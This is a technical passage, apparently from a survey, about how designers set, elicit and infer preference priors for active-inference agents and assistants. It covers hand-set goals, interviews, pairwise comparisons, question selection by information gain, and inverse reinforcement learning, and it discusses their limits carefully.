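| Hard, final goal only | A drop around the 50th episode, then at least six in most episodes |
| Soft, final goal only | A larger drop around the 50th episode, then at least six in most episodes |

Intermediate goals clearly helped. The sharpness of the preferences mattered less, and its effect depended on the rest of the design. Without intermediate goals, agents with soft preferences did slightly better overall, spending 15% of their time in the goal square compared with 14.2% for those with hard preferences. The maximum possible was 20%, because the goal was four moves from the start. Such a small gap, from ten agents of each kind in one tiny grid, is weak evidence for choosing soft preferences.

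The agents with intermediate goals succeeded but learned less. They settled on one of the six routes and repeated it, so they found out little about what their moves did elsewhere in the grid. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though they didn't test this. The tutoring program described earlier, which needs goals within a single lesson, could have the same problem as the agents with intermediate goals. If its designer lays out one path through a topic and the student does well enough on it, the program never learns what else would have worked.

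The drop around the 50th episode happened because the agents sometimes rated sequences they had hardly tried above ones they knew would work. For example, a hard preference might give 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the other eight. An agent that knows a correct route is certain it will pass through three other squares first. Each of these adds −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, of risk, and arriving at the goal adds 0.08, for a total of 13.9. For a sequence it has never tried, the agent may have no idea where it will be at any step. A completely uncertain prediction is closer to the preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square, so it adds only 1.91 nats per step, or 7.6 over four steps. The untried sequence therefore has a much lower risk, though it will probably fail.

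With intermediate goals, each square on the known route matches the preference for that step, and the total risk falls to about 0.33. With only a final goal, the agents still succeeded most of the time because they added up the support for each possible move across all 256 sequences and made the move with the most support, rather than following the single best-rated sequence.

Torresan and colleagues recommend soft preferences to limit this problem, although in their own experiment the agents with soft preferences had the larger drop. A designer who scores every step against the final goal makes every earlier step undesirable. For example, an assistant booking a flight has to go through several screens to complete the booking. If it prefers only the completed booking, it might favour a button whose effect it can't predict over the one it confidently predicts will open the next screen.

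These intermediate goals changed at fixed time steps, with one square for the second step and another for the third. People don't fill in forms at a fixed rate, so a designer would usually do better to change the preferences in response to events, as in the earlier pointing example, where a click on one target moves the preference to the next.

### A simulated person with a mouse

Klar and colleagues' model is a complete example of a preference prior that designers set by hand to imitate a person. The simulated user can move the cursor only left or right. There is a delay of a tenth of a second before it perceives anything, and its view of the cursor is slightly noisy. Its preference prior is a Gaussian, or bell curve, over three observations:

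$$p^*(\text{position},\ \text{hit},\ \text{miss}) = \mathcal{N}\big([T,\,1,\,0],\ \mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,0.01,\,0.001)^2\big)$$

The first bracket holds the preferred values, which are the cursor at the target's centre *T*, a successful click and no misclick. A successful click registers as 1 and a misclick as −1. The second bracket holds the standard deviations, which set how strongly the user prefers each value. Positions are in thousands of pixels, so a standard deviation of 0.01 is 10 pixels.

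The width for position is fairly easy to understand, since being 10 pixels off centre carries a penalty of half a nat. The other two widths are harder to interpret because a click either hits or misses, with nothing in between. In practice they act as fixed penalties. The user loses 5,000 nats at each moment without a successful click, and another 500,000 for a misclick. If the user considers only the present moment, clicking is worthwhile when the chance of a hit is above about 99%.

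Widening the misclick setting from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the penalty for a misclick to 50 nats, and by the same calculation the user should click even when the chance of a hit is only 1%. When Klar and colleagues ran the simulation, the user misclicked many times at a setting of 0.1 and hardly ever at 0.000001. The cursor's path to the target did not clearly change. They suggest that designers could use these widths to create simulated users that put more weight on speed or on accuracy.

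They also switched off information gain because it took too long to compute. The simulated user then only minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, a method control engineers have used for decades. It differs from a classical controller mostly in its uncertain beliefs about where the cursor is, rather than in its preferences.

Klar and colleagues asked six people to click on 18 targets of different widths and distances, ten times each. They fitted the model by hand to one of the six. They took some settings from measurements, such as that person's reaction time and fastest clicking rate. They adjusted the preference prior until the simulated clicks and misclicks resembled human ones. They chose the remaining settings by looking at the cursor paths and at how well the model followed Fitts' law.

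Fitts' law is a standard result about pointing, which predicts the time to reach a target from its distance *D* and width *W*:

$$\text{time} = a + b\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{D}{W}\right)$$

The logarithm measures the target's difficulty in bits. The slope *b* was 0.09 for both the person and the model, so each extra bit of difficulty added 0.09 seconds. The intercept *a* was 0.46 for the person but only 0.22 for the model, so the model was about a quarter of a second too fast on every target. For the easiest target, the fitted lines give 0.37 seconds for the model and 0.61 for the person. The lines accounted for 51% of the variation in the model's times and 41% in the person's, so individual movements also varied a good deal around them.

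The model matched the person better on the cursor's final position. The standard deviation of that position was 17.6 pixels for the model and 19.5 for the person on the widest targets, and 4.7 and 4.8 on the narrowest. Both also tended to stop short of the centre on wide targets, as if using the extra room.

This is good evidence that a preference prior of this form can produce human-like pointing. Klar and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 targets, whereas earlier models often needed new ones for each target. The slower, more careful movements towards difficult targets came from the model's uncertainty about the cursor, with no change to its preferences.

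The fit is much weaker evidence about what the person wanted. Klar and colleagues used the Fitts' law results when choosing the settings, so the matching slopes aren't an independent test. They also didn't check the settings against the other five people, who may have traded speed for accuracy differently. And because many other settings affect the model's movements, a different preference prior combined with a different cursor damping, for example, might fit just as well. Ruling this out would take systematic fitting and tests of whether the fitting method can recover known preferences.

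The preference for the target's centre shows how hard the numbers are to interpret. Klar and colleagues note that a real user may not care about the centre as long as the click hits. But their simulated user plans only 0.24 seconds ahead, and most movements take longer. At the start of a movement, no plan it considers is likely to end in a successful click, so a preference for hits alone would give it almost no basis for choosing among them. The preference for the centre works like an intermediate goal, drawing the cursor in the right direction until a click is within reach. Its width may reflect the short planning horizon as much as what the person cares about.

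Designers don't have to set every number themselves. The robotic arm's designers chose a similar formula and its width, but didn't fix the weight on each object. Each weight is the program's current estimate of the probability that the user wants the arm to touch that object, which the program updates from the user's yes-or-no reactions to movements it proposes. This saves the designer from guessing what the user wants, but the weights have the same drawback as the heating controller's average because they also average over what the user might want. If all four objects have a weight of one half, every pair may be equally likely, or the program may have narrowed the choice to either the top two or the bottom two. The part of the program that moves the arm receives only the weights, so it acts on the same preferences in both cases.

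## Eliciting preferences by asking people

A designer can ask the user about their preferences instead of guessing the numbers in a preference prior. Statisticians have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. When data are scarce, they interview an expert, such as a doctor who knows roughly how often a drug fails, and turn the answers into a probability distribution. That distribution describes the expert's beliefs, not her preferences, but it has the same mathematical form as a preference prior, so many of the methods carry over.

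Methods for eliciting prior distributions can be applied to preferences, but their problems carry over too. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed work on these methods and concluded that it was still far from producing tools that most people who build statistical models would use. One reason is that the questions people find easiest to answer usually reveal the least about the distribution. This trade-off affects every format below.

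### Asking for numbers

The most direct method is to ask people how much probability each outcome should get. According to the review, most people can't express what they know as probabilities, but they will produce numbers if asked. The question is also rather odd when applied to preferences. A doctor who thinks a drug fails in 10% of patients can check this by counting patients, but a user who gives 0.9 to being left alone has made no forecast to check. Statisticians can also encourage careful answers by paying experts according to how well their probabilities match later events, but this doesn't work for preferences because no later event settles whether a user stated one correctly.

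Some methods avoid asking for probabilities directly. In the roulette method, the person distributes chips among bins, and each bin's share of the chips becomes its probability. For example, the user of a heating controller might spread 20 chips over temperatures from 16°C to 24°C. This is pleasant to do, but if the user leaves the 16°C bin empty, its probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A controller that applied this literally would choose any other outcome over 16°C. The designer therefore has to give empty bins some small probability, and the size of the penalty depends on which one. A probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6 nats, and 0.0001 gives 9.2.

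Another method asks people for values instead of probabilities, such as the temperature that the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. The review cites an experiment with 103 people in which this worked slightly better than asking for probabilities. It also warns against asking for variances, which people understand and estimate poorly. For a preference, the natural version is to ask which temperature the user likes and how far it can drift before they mind. "Mind" is vague, but comparing the drift with another annoyance makes it measurable. Suppose the user likes 20°C and would find a room at 18°C about as annoying as one interruption, which carried a penalty of 0.41 nats in the messaging assistant. For a bell curve centred on 20°C to give the same penalty at 18°C, its standard deviation must be about 2.2°C.

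Ratings, such as a slider from "terrible" to "excellent", take less thought, but the way people use the scale drifts. A mediocre draft may get 70 out of 100 after three awful ones, when it might have got 40 if it had come first.

All of these methods work poorly when preferences depend on one another. Someone may want long emails to be formal and short ones casual, but separate questions about length and formality would not reveal this. A common statistical method needs 55 numbers to describe how ten attributes vary together. People are known to be bad at judging such relationships, but they can compare two whole emails and pick one.

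### Comparing options

The standard model of such a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. When the log preference serves as the utility, the probability that a person picks option A over option B is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p^*(A)^{1/s}}{p^*(A)^{1/s} + p^*(B)^{1/s}}$$

Here *s* is the amount of noise in the person's choices. If *s* is 1, someone whose preference prior gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B picks A 90% of the time. If *s* is 2, they pick A only 75% of the time. But someone with a milder prior, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, would also pick A 75% of the time if their *s* were 1, so we couldn't tell the two people apart however many times they chose between A and B.

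*Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) proves that if people chose without any noise, their answers would reveal only the order of their preferences, because any distribution with the same order would fit equally well. Someone who picks A every time might love A or only slightly favour it. The system therefore has to infer the strength of people's preferences from how inconsistently they choose, and it can do this only if it knows how noisy their choices are.

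Using an option's share of wins as the user's preference for it is also a mistake. Suppose a user's preference prior gives 0.90 to friendly emails, 0.09 to neutral ones and 0.01 to stiff ones, and the system shows every pair equally often. With *s* equal to 1, friendly emails get 63% of the wins, neutral ones 33% and stiff ones 4%. Neutral emails get this many wins because half their comparisons are against stiff ones. A system that stored these shares would greatly understate the strength of the user's preferences. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) derives the exact correction for continuous options, again assuming that the noise level is known.

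The two methods can learn complicated distributions from comparisons or rankings alone, but they need a lot of them. The 2024 method uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. In the main tests it got 100 questions for each dimension, so a ten-dimensional distribution took 1,000 questions, each asking for a ranking of five options. Few people would answer that many to set up an email assistant. Pairs are easier to judge but less informative. In a two-dimensional test with 100 questions, the error was 0.70 with pairs, 0.17 with rankings of five and 0.11 with rankings of ten. The error measures how far probability would have to move to turn the estimate into the true distribution. The 2025 method needs only pairs, but it takes hundreds to thousands of them. In both papers, simulated experts supplied the answers, except in one test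 where a language model ranked 220 sets of Californian housing data.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six interfaces for collecting people's preferences in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022 and posted in October 2026. They analysed the answers of 360 online participants, who each used one interface to guide a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Some participants rated one result at a time or chose between two. Others saw several results at once and rated them, ranked them with or without ties, or placed them on a labelled scale that allowed ties.

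Rating one result at a time took more rounds than choosing between two or rating several. Longer lists took more time per round, but Ou and colleagues report no significant difference in time per result between choosing from a pair and ranking a list with ties. On the text task, people who ranked with ties reported average satisfaction of 74 out of 100, compared with 64 for those who compared pairs, but a broader analysis of the interfaces found no significant differences. Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled scale because it records both the order of results and the distances between them. Their evidence for choosing it over the other two ranking interfaces is weak on the text task, because the differences in the program's estimate of user satisfaction were not statistically significant.

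Every interface had an "I don't know" option. Their most useful finding for a preference prior may be that people who had to rank without ties used this option significantly more often than people who could tie. Some people in the first group presumably liked the results equally. The system can use a tie to give two outcomes similar probabilities, but it can learn very little from "I don't know", so an interface that forbids ties loses information about real preferences. The program that learned from these rankings discarded both kinds of answer anyway, because it couldn't represent a tie.

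### Choosing the next question

If people will answer only a few questions, the system should choose them carefully. The review by Mikkola and colleagues favours treating the interview as Bayesian inference, in which the interviewer starts with a belief about what the expert thinks and updates it after each answer. For a preference prior, the system holds a belief about the user's preferences and can ask the question with the highest information gain.

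Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that its user wants formal emails or casual ones. It can show a draft and ask whether the user likes it. A user who wants formal emails would say yes with probability 0.8, and one who wants casual emails with probability 0.3. A yes raises the probability of "formal" from 0.5 to 0.73, and a no lowers it to 0.22. The information gain averages over both answers:

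$$\text{information gain} = H\big(P(\text{yes})\big) - \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[H\big(P(\text{yes}\mid h)\big)\Big]$$

*H* is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, which reaches its maximum of one bit when both answers are equally likely. The average is over the hypotheses *h* about the user. The chance of a yes is 0.55, so the first term is 0.993 bits. If the assistant already knew which kind of user it had, the remaining uncertainty about the answer would average 0.802 bits. The question therefore yields 0.993 − 0.802 ≈ 0.19 bits on average.

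The two kinds of user would approve a second draft with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The overall chance of a yes is again 0.55, so the assistant is just as unsure of the answer. But the information gain is only 0.007 bits, because both kinds of user are about as likely to say no as yes. The assistant would need roughly 26 such answers to learn as much as it did from the first draft. If it chose questions by how unpredictable the answer is, it would rate the two equally. If it chose by information gain, it would prefer the question on which different users would disagree. Such questions also tend to be easier to answer, since the user has a definite opinion.

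The rule has limits. It relies on the assumed probabilities of each answer, and it counts any knowledge about the user as useful, even if it would never change what the assistant does. It also doesn't account for how bothersome a question is to answer. Expected free energy can account for this in its pragmatic term, as an interruption, but only if the designer has put a preference about interruptions in the prior.

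### What people look at when they choose

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person takes everything about both options into account. Suppose a user watches two videos of a robot carrying coffee and chooses the one where the mug stays upright, without noticing how close the robot came to someone's head. The robot would also treat the choice as evidence about how much distance the user prefers.

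Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, put attention into the model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\Big(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,\big[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\big]\Big)}$$

Each φ measures one feature of a movement, such as its distance from a person, and *w* is how much the user cares about that feature. The attention β can differ between features. When β is zero, the feature does not affect the user's answer, so the answer gives no information about how much the user cares about that feature.

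Their robot first learns from demonstrations and works out which features the teacher neglected. It discards its conclusions about those features, keeps the rest, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so when it uses information gain to select pairs of movements, it picks pairs that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the user which feature to watch. In simulations, the revised starting belief improved the robot's score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection.

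Twelve people then tried four versions, with and without the revised belief and the explanation. For each version, they answered ten questions on each of two tasks. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanation also made questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. One participant said they "liked balancing" the features themselves.

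The simulations with one neglected feature support that participant's point. Explanations helped early on but later made the robot worse, because answers about a single feature don't show how much it matters relative to the others. The robot could learn that the user wants distance from people without learning how much spilled coffee the user would accept to keep that distance.

Merker and colleagues also assigned participants their preferences. They told participants to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and the person, showed them three good examples, and scored the robot against fixed weights. This tests whether people can convey a given preference through comparisons. It doesn't test the harder case, where people are still working out what they want and the questions themselves might influence them.

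### Approving or rejecting a preview

An even simpler format shows the person one proposed action and asks whether it is acceptable. Fraser Paterson and colleagues tested this format with a simulated user in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*. Only the user knows which two of four objects the arm should touch, and the system initially treats the six possible pairs as equally likely.

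In each round, the program's arm controller generates 32 or 64 possible movements. Another part of the program, the broker, shows the user a preview of the one whose approval or rejection would give the most information about the pair. After the user approves or rejects it, the broker updates its belief with Bayes' rule and recalculates each object's weight, which is the probability that it is a target. The controller then generates new movements and carries out the start of the one that best fits the weights.

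Paterson and colleagues ran this 576 times, using arms with three to six links. The arm touched both targets at once in 423 runs, or 73.4%. When they gave the controller the true targets, it succeeded in 564 of 576 runs, or 97.9%. They also checked how often the broker's most probable pair at the end of a run was correct.

| Links in the arm | Success when told the targets | Success when asking | Most probable pair was right |
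|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| 5 | 97% | 72% | 25% |
| 6 | 95% | 78% | 17% |

Random guessing would be right one time in six, or 17%. The broker in the six-link arm therefore identified the user's wish no better than chance, even though that arm did best at the task.

The arm can succeed without knowing what the user wants because touching the wrong objects carries no penalty, and it needs to touch both targets together only once. If the broker has learned nothing, every object has a weight of one half, and the controller tries to cover as many objects as it can. A flexible arm can touch several at once and include the right two by luck. This would also explain why asking reduced success most for the three-link arm and least for the six-link arm. Since a run ended as soon as the arm succeeded, some runs probably stopped before the user had given the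 broker much information. Testing an arm that ignored the user and always gave the objects equal weight would show how much the answers contributed, but the study compares asking only with being told what the user wants.

The simulated user was also easier to learn from than a real person would be. It calculated how well a preview suited its targets compared with all the other movements the controller had generated, and approved with a probability that depended on the result. The broker used the same formula to interpret the answer, so it knew exactly how likely each answer was for every possible pair. A real person would not see the other 31 or 63 movements. Each preview also covered only 0.06 to 0.12 seconds of movement, so a person might not see any difference between a good one and a bad one.

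A mismatch between the user and the formula can lead the assistant to the wrong conclusion as well as slow its learning. In the earlier email example, the formula assumes that users who want formal emails approve the formal draft with probability 0.8, and those who want casual ones approve it with probability 0.3. But a user who wants casual emails might be polite and approve it 60% of the time. Each yes adds 0.98 nats of evidence for "formal", and each no removes 1.25. On average, every answer adds about 0.09 nats of evidence for the wrong conclusion, so the assistant tends to become more certain of it the more it asks. With these numbers, this happens with anyone who wants casual emails but approves formal drafts more than about 56% of the time. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show how the arm would perform with such a mismatch or with real people.

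The simulated user was also unaffected by how often it had to answer. In the successful runs with six links, the arm typically needed about 50 answers for 1.5 seconds of movement. A person who took two seconds per answer would spend more than a minute and a half approving previews.

### Treating an uncertain wish as a weak one

The broker's weights treat a 50% chance that the user wants an object touched as if the user half wanted it touched. This sounds like the mistake of confusing a belief about preferences with the preferences, but for choosing the next movement it can be exactly right. The controller scores a movement by adding up a penalty for each object that it leaves uncovered, multiplied by that object's weight:

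$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\Big[\sum_k z_k B_k\Big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[z_k]\, B_k$$

Here *z*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 if object *k* is a target and 0 otherwise, and *B*<sub>*k*</sub> is the penalty, which is zero when the arm covers the object and negative otherwise. The left side scores the movement separately for each possible pair of targets and averages the results. The right side uses only the weights. The two sides are equal, so giving the controller the broker's full belief would not change the movement it chooses.

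This works because the log preference is a sum with one term per object. In the task, however, touching only one of two targets counts as a failure. If the broker has narrowed the choice to the top two objects or the bottom two, a movement that covers the top two has an even chance of success, while one that covers the left two has none. Both movements get the same score because every object has a weight of one half. When a wish is all or nothing, the weights can therefore lose information that matters even for choosing the current action.

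Averages lose more when the controller has to decide whether to ask again. The new user of the earlier heating controller gives 0.99 to one of two temperatures, and the controller considers each equally likely to be the preferred one. If it picks one without asking, its expected pragmatic value is 0.5 × ln 0.99 + 0.5 × ln 0.01, or about −2.31. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, the value is ln 0.99, or about −0.01. Asking therefore adds 2.30 nats, far more than the 0.41 penalty for interrupting. For a user who gives both temperatures 0.5, the value is ln 0.5 whatever the answer, so asking adds nothing. A controller that stores only the average also assigns 0.5 to both temperatures for the new user, so it calculates no benefit from asking and never asks.

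The robotic arm avoids this loss because its broker keeps the full belief for choosing questions. But the broker asks a question every round without deciding whether it is worth asking, since its score doesn't include the burden on the user.

### Letting a language model ask

These methods all need a list of possible preferences before the first question, but in conversation people add preferences that nobody listed. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients, then says they want a vanilla cake for 12 people, and only after being asked a question mentions that the cake can't contain dairy.

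Ma and colleagues' system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals that would fit the conversation so far, and to remove those that no longer do. In one version, the model then compares the remaining sets in pairs and picks the more likely of each pair. The system counts each set's wins and losses, and acts on those with a high enough win rate and a low enough variance. It can use the others to choose what to talk about next. Because the goals are in ordinary language, a user could read the list and correct it. Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and programming, with users simulated by language models that were given written profiles. They report that it served these users' goals better than systems that worked from the conversation alone.

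The win rates measure how often the language model judged one set of goals more likely than another, and every judgement draws on the same conversation. Making more comparisons lowers the variance, so the system can look more certain about the user even though the user has said nothing new.

Language models can also turn a stated preference into numbers. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants looked at images and described in their own words how a robot should move there, including its speed and its distance from people. Two language models converted the descriptions into rules and numerical preferences. Participants rated both models positively on the relevance of the rules and the clarity of the explanations, but the robot never moved according to the numbers. Someone who says "Keep well away from children" may agree with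 the resulting rule but still find the distance too small when they see it.

Statisticians handle this by showing experts the fitted distribution and letting them revise their answers. Language models make it possible to do the same in words. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tried this in two studies with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. Some participants could affirm or remove parts of a written summary of their inferred preferences. Checking a summary takes less effort than writing one, but the choice blindness experiments are a reason not to trust every confirmation.

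People may not want a system to ask them questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people in the United States judged replies to 230 user messages. For each message they saw a direct answer, a question that clarified the task or kept the conversation going, and a question that showed curiosity about the topic. Every message gave a reason to ask something, such as uncertainty, a dilemma or a wish to learn, but people still preferred the direct answer most often. They were most open to questions when the message asked for advice or concerned creative work or research. They judged only a single reply, so the study doesn't measure whether a question would have improved later answers enough to justify asking it.

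## Inferring preferences from behaviour

People reveal something about their preferences just by using software. Someone who rewrites the greeting on every email an assistant drafts probably doesn't like its greetings. This evidence is often plentiful and takes no extra effort from the user. But what people do depends on what they believe as well as what they want. A user who never touches a useful setting may not want it, or may not know it exists.

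### Learning what an expert usually sees

The simulated car in the valley, described earlier, has to drive away from its target to gain momentum. A designer who puts a single bell curve around the target penalises that first move. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, avoid the problem by learning the preference prior from recordings of an expert. They train a neural network to predict the expert's next observation from the current one, and then use that prediction as the agent's preference:

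$$p^*(o_{t+1}) = p_{\text{expert}}(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)$$

The preferred observation now depends on where the car is. At the bottom of the valley, the agent prefers whatever the expert usually saw next from there, even if that means backing away from the target. The agent's reward at each step is the log preference plus an information term. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then finds the actions that give the most total reward over the whole run.

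Shin and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations and tried the method on three standard control problems. On the car problem, agents with a fixed bell curve made little progress, while those with learned preferences did much better. Learned preferences also helped agents balance a pole on a moving cart. Dropping the information term made little difference. Copying the expert's actions worked about as well for the car and better for the pole, so the results support using this method over hand-set goals, but not over imitation.

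The experts were computer programs already trained to solve these problems, so what they saw next was generally something that helped. People often see things they don't want to see. For example, a driver waiting at a red light will probably still see red one second later. If that happens 97% of the time, the network gives red a probability of 0.97 and green 0.03, so the agent prefers red by about 3.5 nats. An assistant with this preference would keep the lights red if it could control them. Shin and colleagues say their approach removes the usual ambiguity in inferring goals, but it does this by assuming that experts want whatever they normally observe.

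### Learning from whatever happens

An agent can also learn preferences from its own experience, without an expert. In the comparison of active inference with Q-learning on the FrozenLake grid game, one agent started with no preference between the goal, the hole and the ordinary squares. It learned preferences by counting what it observed, like the agent described earlier that came to prefer obstacles. It came to seek whichever outcome it kept reaching, which was the goal in some runs and the hole in others.

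A fall counted heavily because the agent couldn't climb out, so it went on observing the hole until the episode ended. Suppose it starts with one count for each outcome, falls in on the third of 15 steps, and stays there. It now has 14 counts for the hole, three for ordinary squares and one for the goal. Its preference prior gives the hole 0.78 and the goal 0.06, a difference of 2.6 nats after a single accident. (The real agent kept a separate tally for each time step, but one tally is enough to show the effect.)

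The researchers didn't regard this as a failure, because by their standard an agent succeeds if it settles into consistent behaviour and keeps it up. That standard may suit a theory of how organisms persist, but an assistant is supposed to serve someone else, and the assistant partly determines what behaviour there is to count.

For example, suppose an assistant writes either formal or casual emails and starts with one count for each style. If each style reliably comes out as intended and there is nothing to learn, sampling in proportion to exp(−*G*) means choosing each style with the probability that the preference prior gives it. Each email then adds one to the count for its style, a process known as Pólya's urn. The share of formal emails eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, regardless of the user's taste. Engagement data from deployed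 products can be circular in a similar way, because people can only click on what they see.

To learn anything about the user, the assistant has to observe what the user does with the emails, such as which ones they send unchanged.

### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's choices as evidence about what they were trying to achieve. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Economists had been doing much the same thing since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain in their survey of the two fields. Both usually assume that people choose an action *a* in a state *s* with probability

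$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)$$

Here *Q* is the value of the action, including everything it leads to later, and σ is the amount of randomness. Active inference uses the same rule to select actions when σ is 1 and information gain is left out. A designer can turn the inferred reward into a preference prior with the exponential formula given earlier.

In a common version, the designer lists the features that might matter, such as travel time, hills and scenery for a route. The program assigns an initial weight to each feature, calculates how someone with those weights would travel, and compares the result with real journeys. If real travellers climb fewer hills than the simulated ones, the program adjusts the weight to make hills less attractive and repeats the comparison. It stops when the simulated travellers encounter as much of each feature, on average, as the real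 ones do.

Inferring preferences from behaviour can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method, a Google Maps system by Matt Barnes and colleagues (2024). The system learned from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. This is good evidence that past journeys can improve route recommendations on the same roads, but it is harder to establish whether the learned weights represent what travellers want.

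The two fields also explain the randomness differently. Economists attribute it to things that the person knows and the observer doesn't. A cyclist who takes the flat route one day in four may be carrying shopping on those days. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually treat the randomness as part of how the person acts. Both fields use the same formula, but an assistant that treated the flat route as a lapse would try to correct a sensible decision.

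Even with unlimited data, the choices reveal only differences in long-run value:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')}{\sigma}$$

In a problem with ten states and three actions, a person's choice probabilities give 20 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count 321 in a full description of that person's rewards, beliefs and patience.

Some of this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person believes. Attach any number *h* to each state, and let β be the discount factor, which sets how much the person values later rewards. The altered reward

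$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big] - h(s)$$

then produces exactly the same behaviour as the original reward *r*. The person gains *h* on entering a state and gives it back on leaving.

Suppose a user taps a gear icon to open an app's settings screen, then turns off notifications. One explanation gives the user 1 point for turning off notifications and nothing for the taps. Another also gives 5 points for tapping the gear and takes away 5 for leaving the settings screen. If we ignore discounting, every complete visit earns the same total under both explanations, so we couldn't distinguish them from records of visits. Now suppose the designers make the gear open a help page instead. The first explanation gives the user no reason to tap it, but under the second the tap still earns 5 points that the user never loses, so the model predicts that the user will tap the gear repeatedly.

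### What the person wants and what the person believes

The ambiguity is worse when the observer doesn't know the person's beliefs. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) presents the complete class theorem from statistics as showing that any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and costs. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Friston et al. add that the pair need not be unique, so different beliefs combined with different costs can lead to the same decisions.

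Friston and colleagues suggest that active inference resolves the ambiguity between beliefs and costs in one sense, by replacing the costs with prior beliefs about where the agent will go. Theorists then have one kind of quantity to work with instead of two. But a designer still needs to know whether a user who keeps opening the wrong menu is confused or looking for something else.

Suppose a user is looking for a setting that could be in menu A or menu B. Over many visits, they open A first 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. If σ is 1 and the user would learn equally much from either menu, then

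$$\text{log-odds} = (q_A - q_B)\times\big[\ln p^*(\text{found}) - \ln p^*(\text{not found})\big]$$

where *q* is the user's own estimate of the chance of finding the setting in each menu. The first factor is a belief and the second is a preference. Their product is 1 for all of these people:

| Believed advantage of menu A | Preference for finding the setting | Preference prior (found / not found) |
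|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 0.88 / 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 0.99995 / 0.00005 |
| −0.5 | −2 nats | 0.12 / 0.88 |

The person in the top row is fairly sure where the setting is and moderately keen to find it. The next person has little idea where it is but badly wants it. The person in the bottom row wants to fail and mixes up the menus. A million more visits would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not rule out any of these people, so the preference is not identifiable from these data.

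An assistant should treat the three people differently. Suppose it can raise the chance of finding the setting by 0.1, but only by interrupting, which is a loss of 0.41 nats, as in the messaging example. The help is worth 0.2 nats to the first person and 1.0 to the second, so only the second would want the interruption. The third would not want the help even without an interruption.

Nobody would take the third explanation seriously, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that choosing the simplest account that fits the behaviour doesn't rule it out. They divide behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into actions. Reversing both leaves the actions unchanged, and describing the reversed pair takes little more than two extra minus signs.

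Other strange accounts can be simpler than the truth. The person might be perfectly rational and want exactly the actions they took, mistakes included, or they might want nothing and act by reflex. A true account would have to describe both their real preferences and all their biases, which could easily make it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about preferences or rationality that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. We constantly make such assumptions about each other, which is why the third explanation seems absurd.

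### Finding out what the person believes

The most direct remedy is to measure the beliefs, which the economist Charles Manski argued for in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). Economists typically inferred preferences from choices by assuming what people expected to happen, but the same choices could fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Manski recommended asking people to state their expectations as probabilities. If the user looking for the setting gives menu A a 60% chance and menu B 50%, the believed advantage is 0.1 and the preference must be 10 nats.

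A researcher can reward accurate answers about where a setting is because a belief about its location, unlike a stated preference, can be right or wrong.

Another approach is to infer people's beliefs from how they act on tasks where their goal is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about their chances from their choice of serve. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) first uses tasks with known goals to learn how a person thinks the controls work, and then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals on new tasks.

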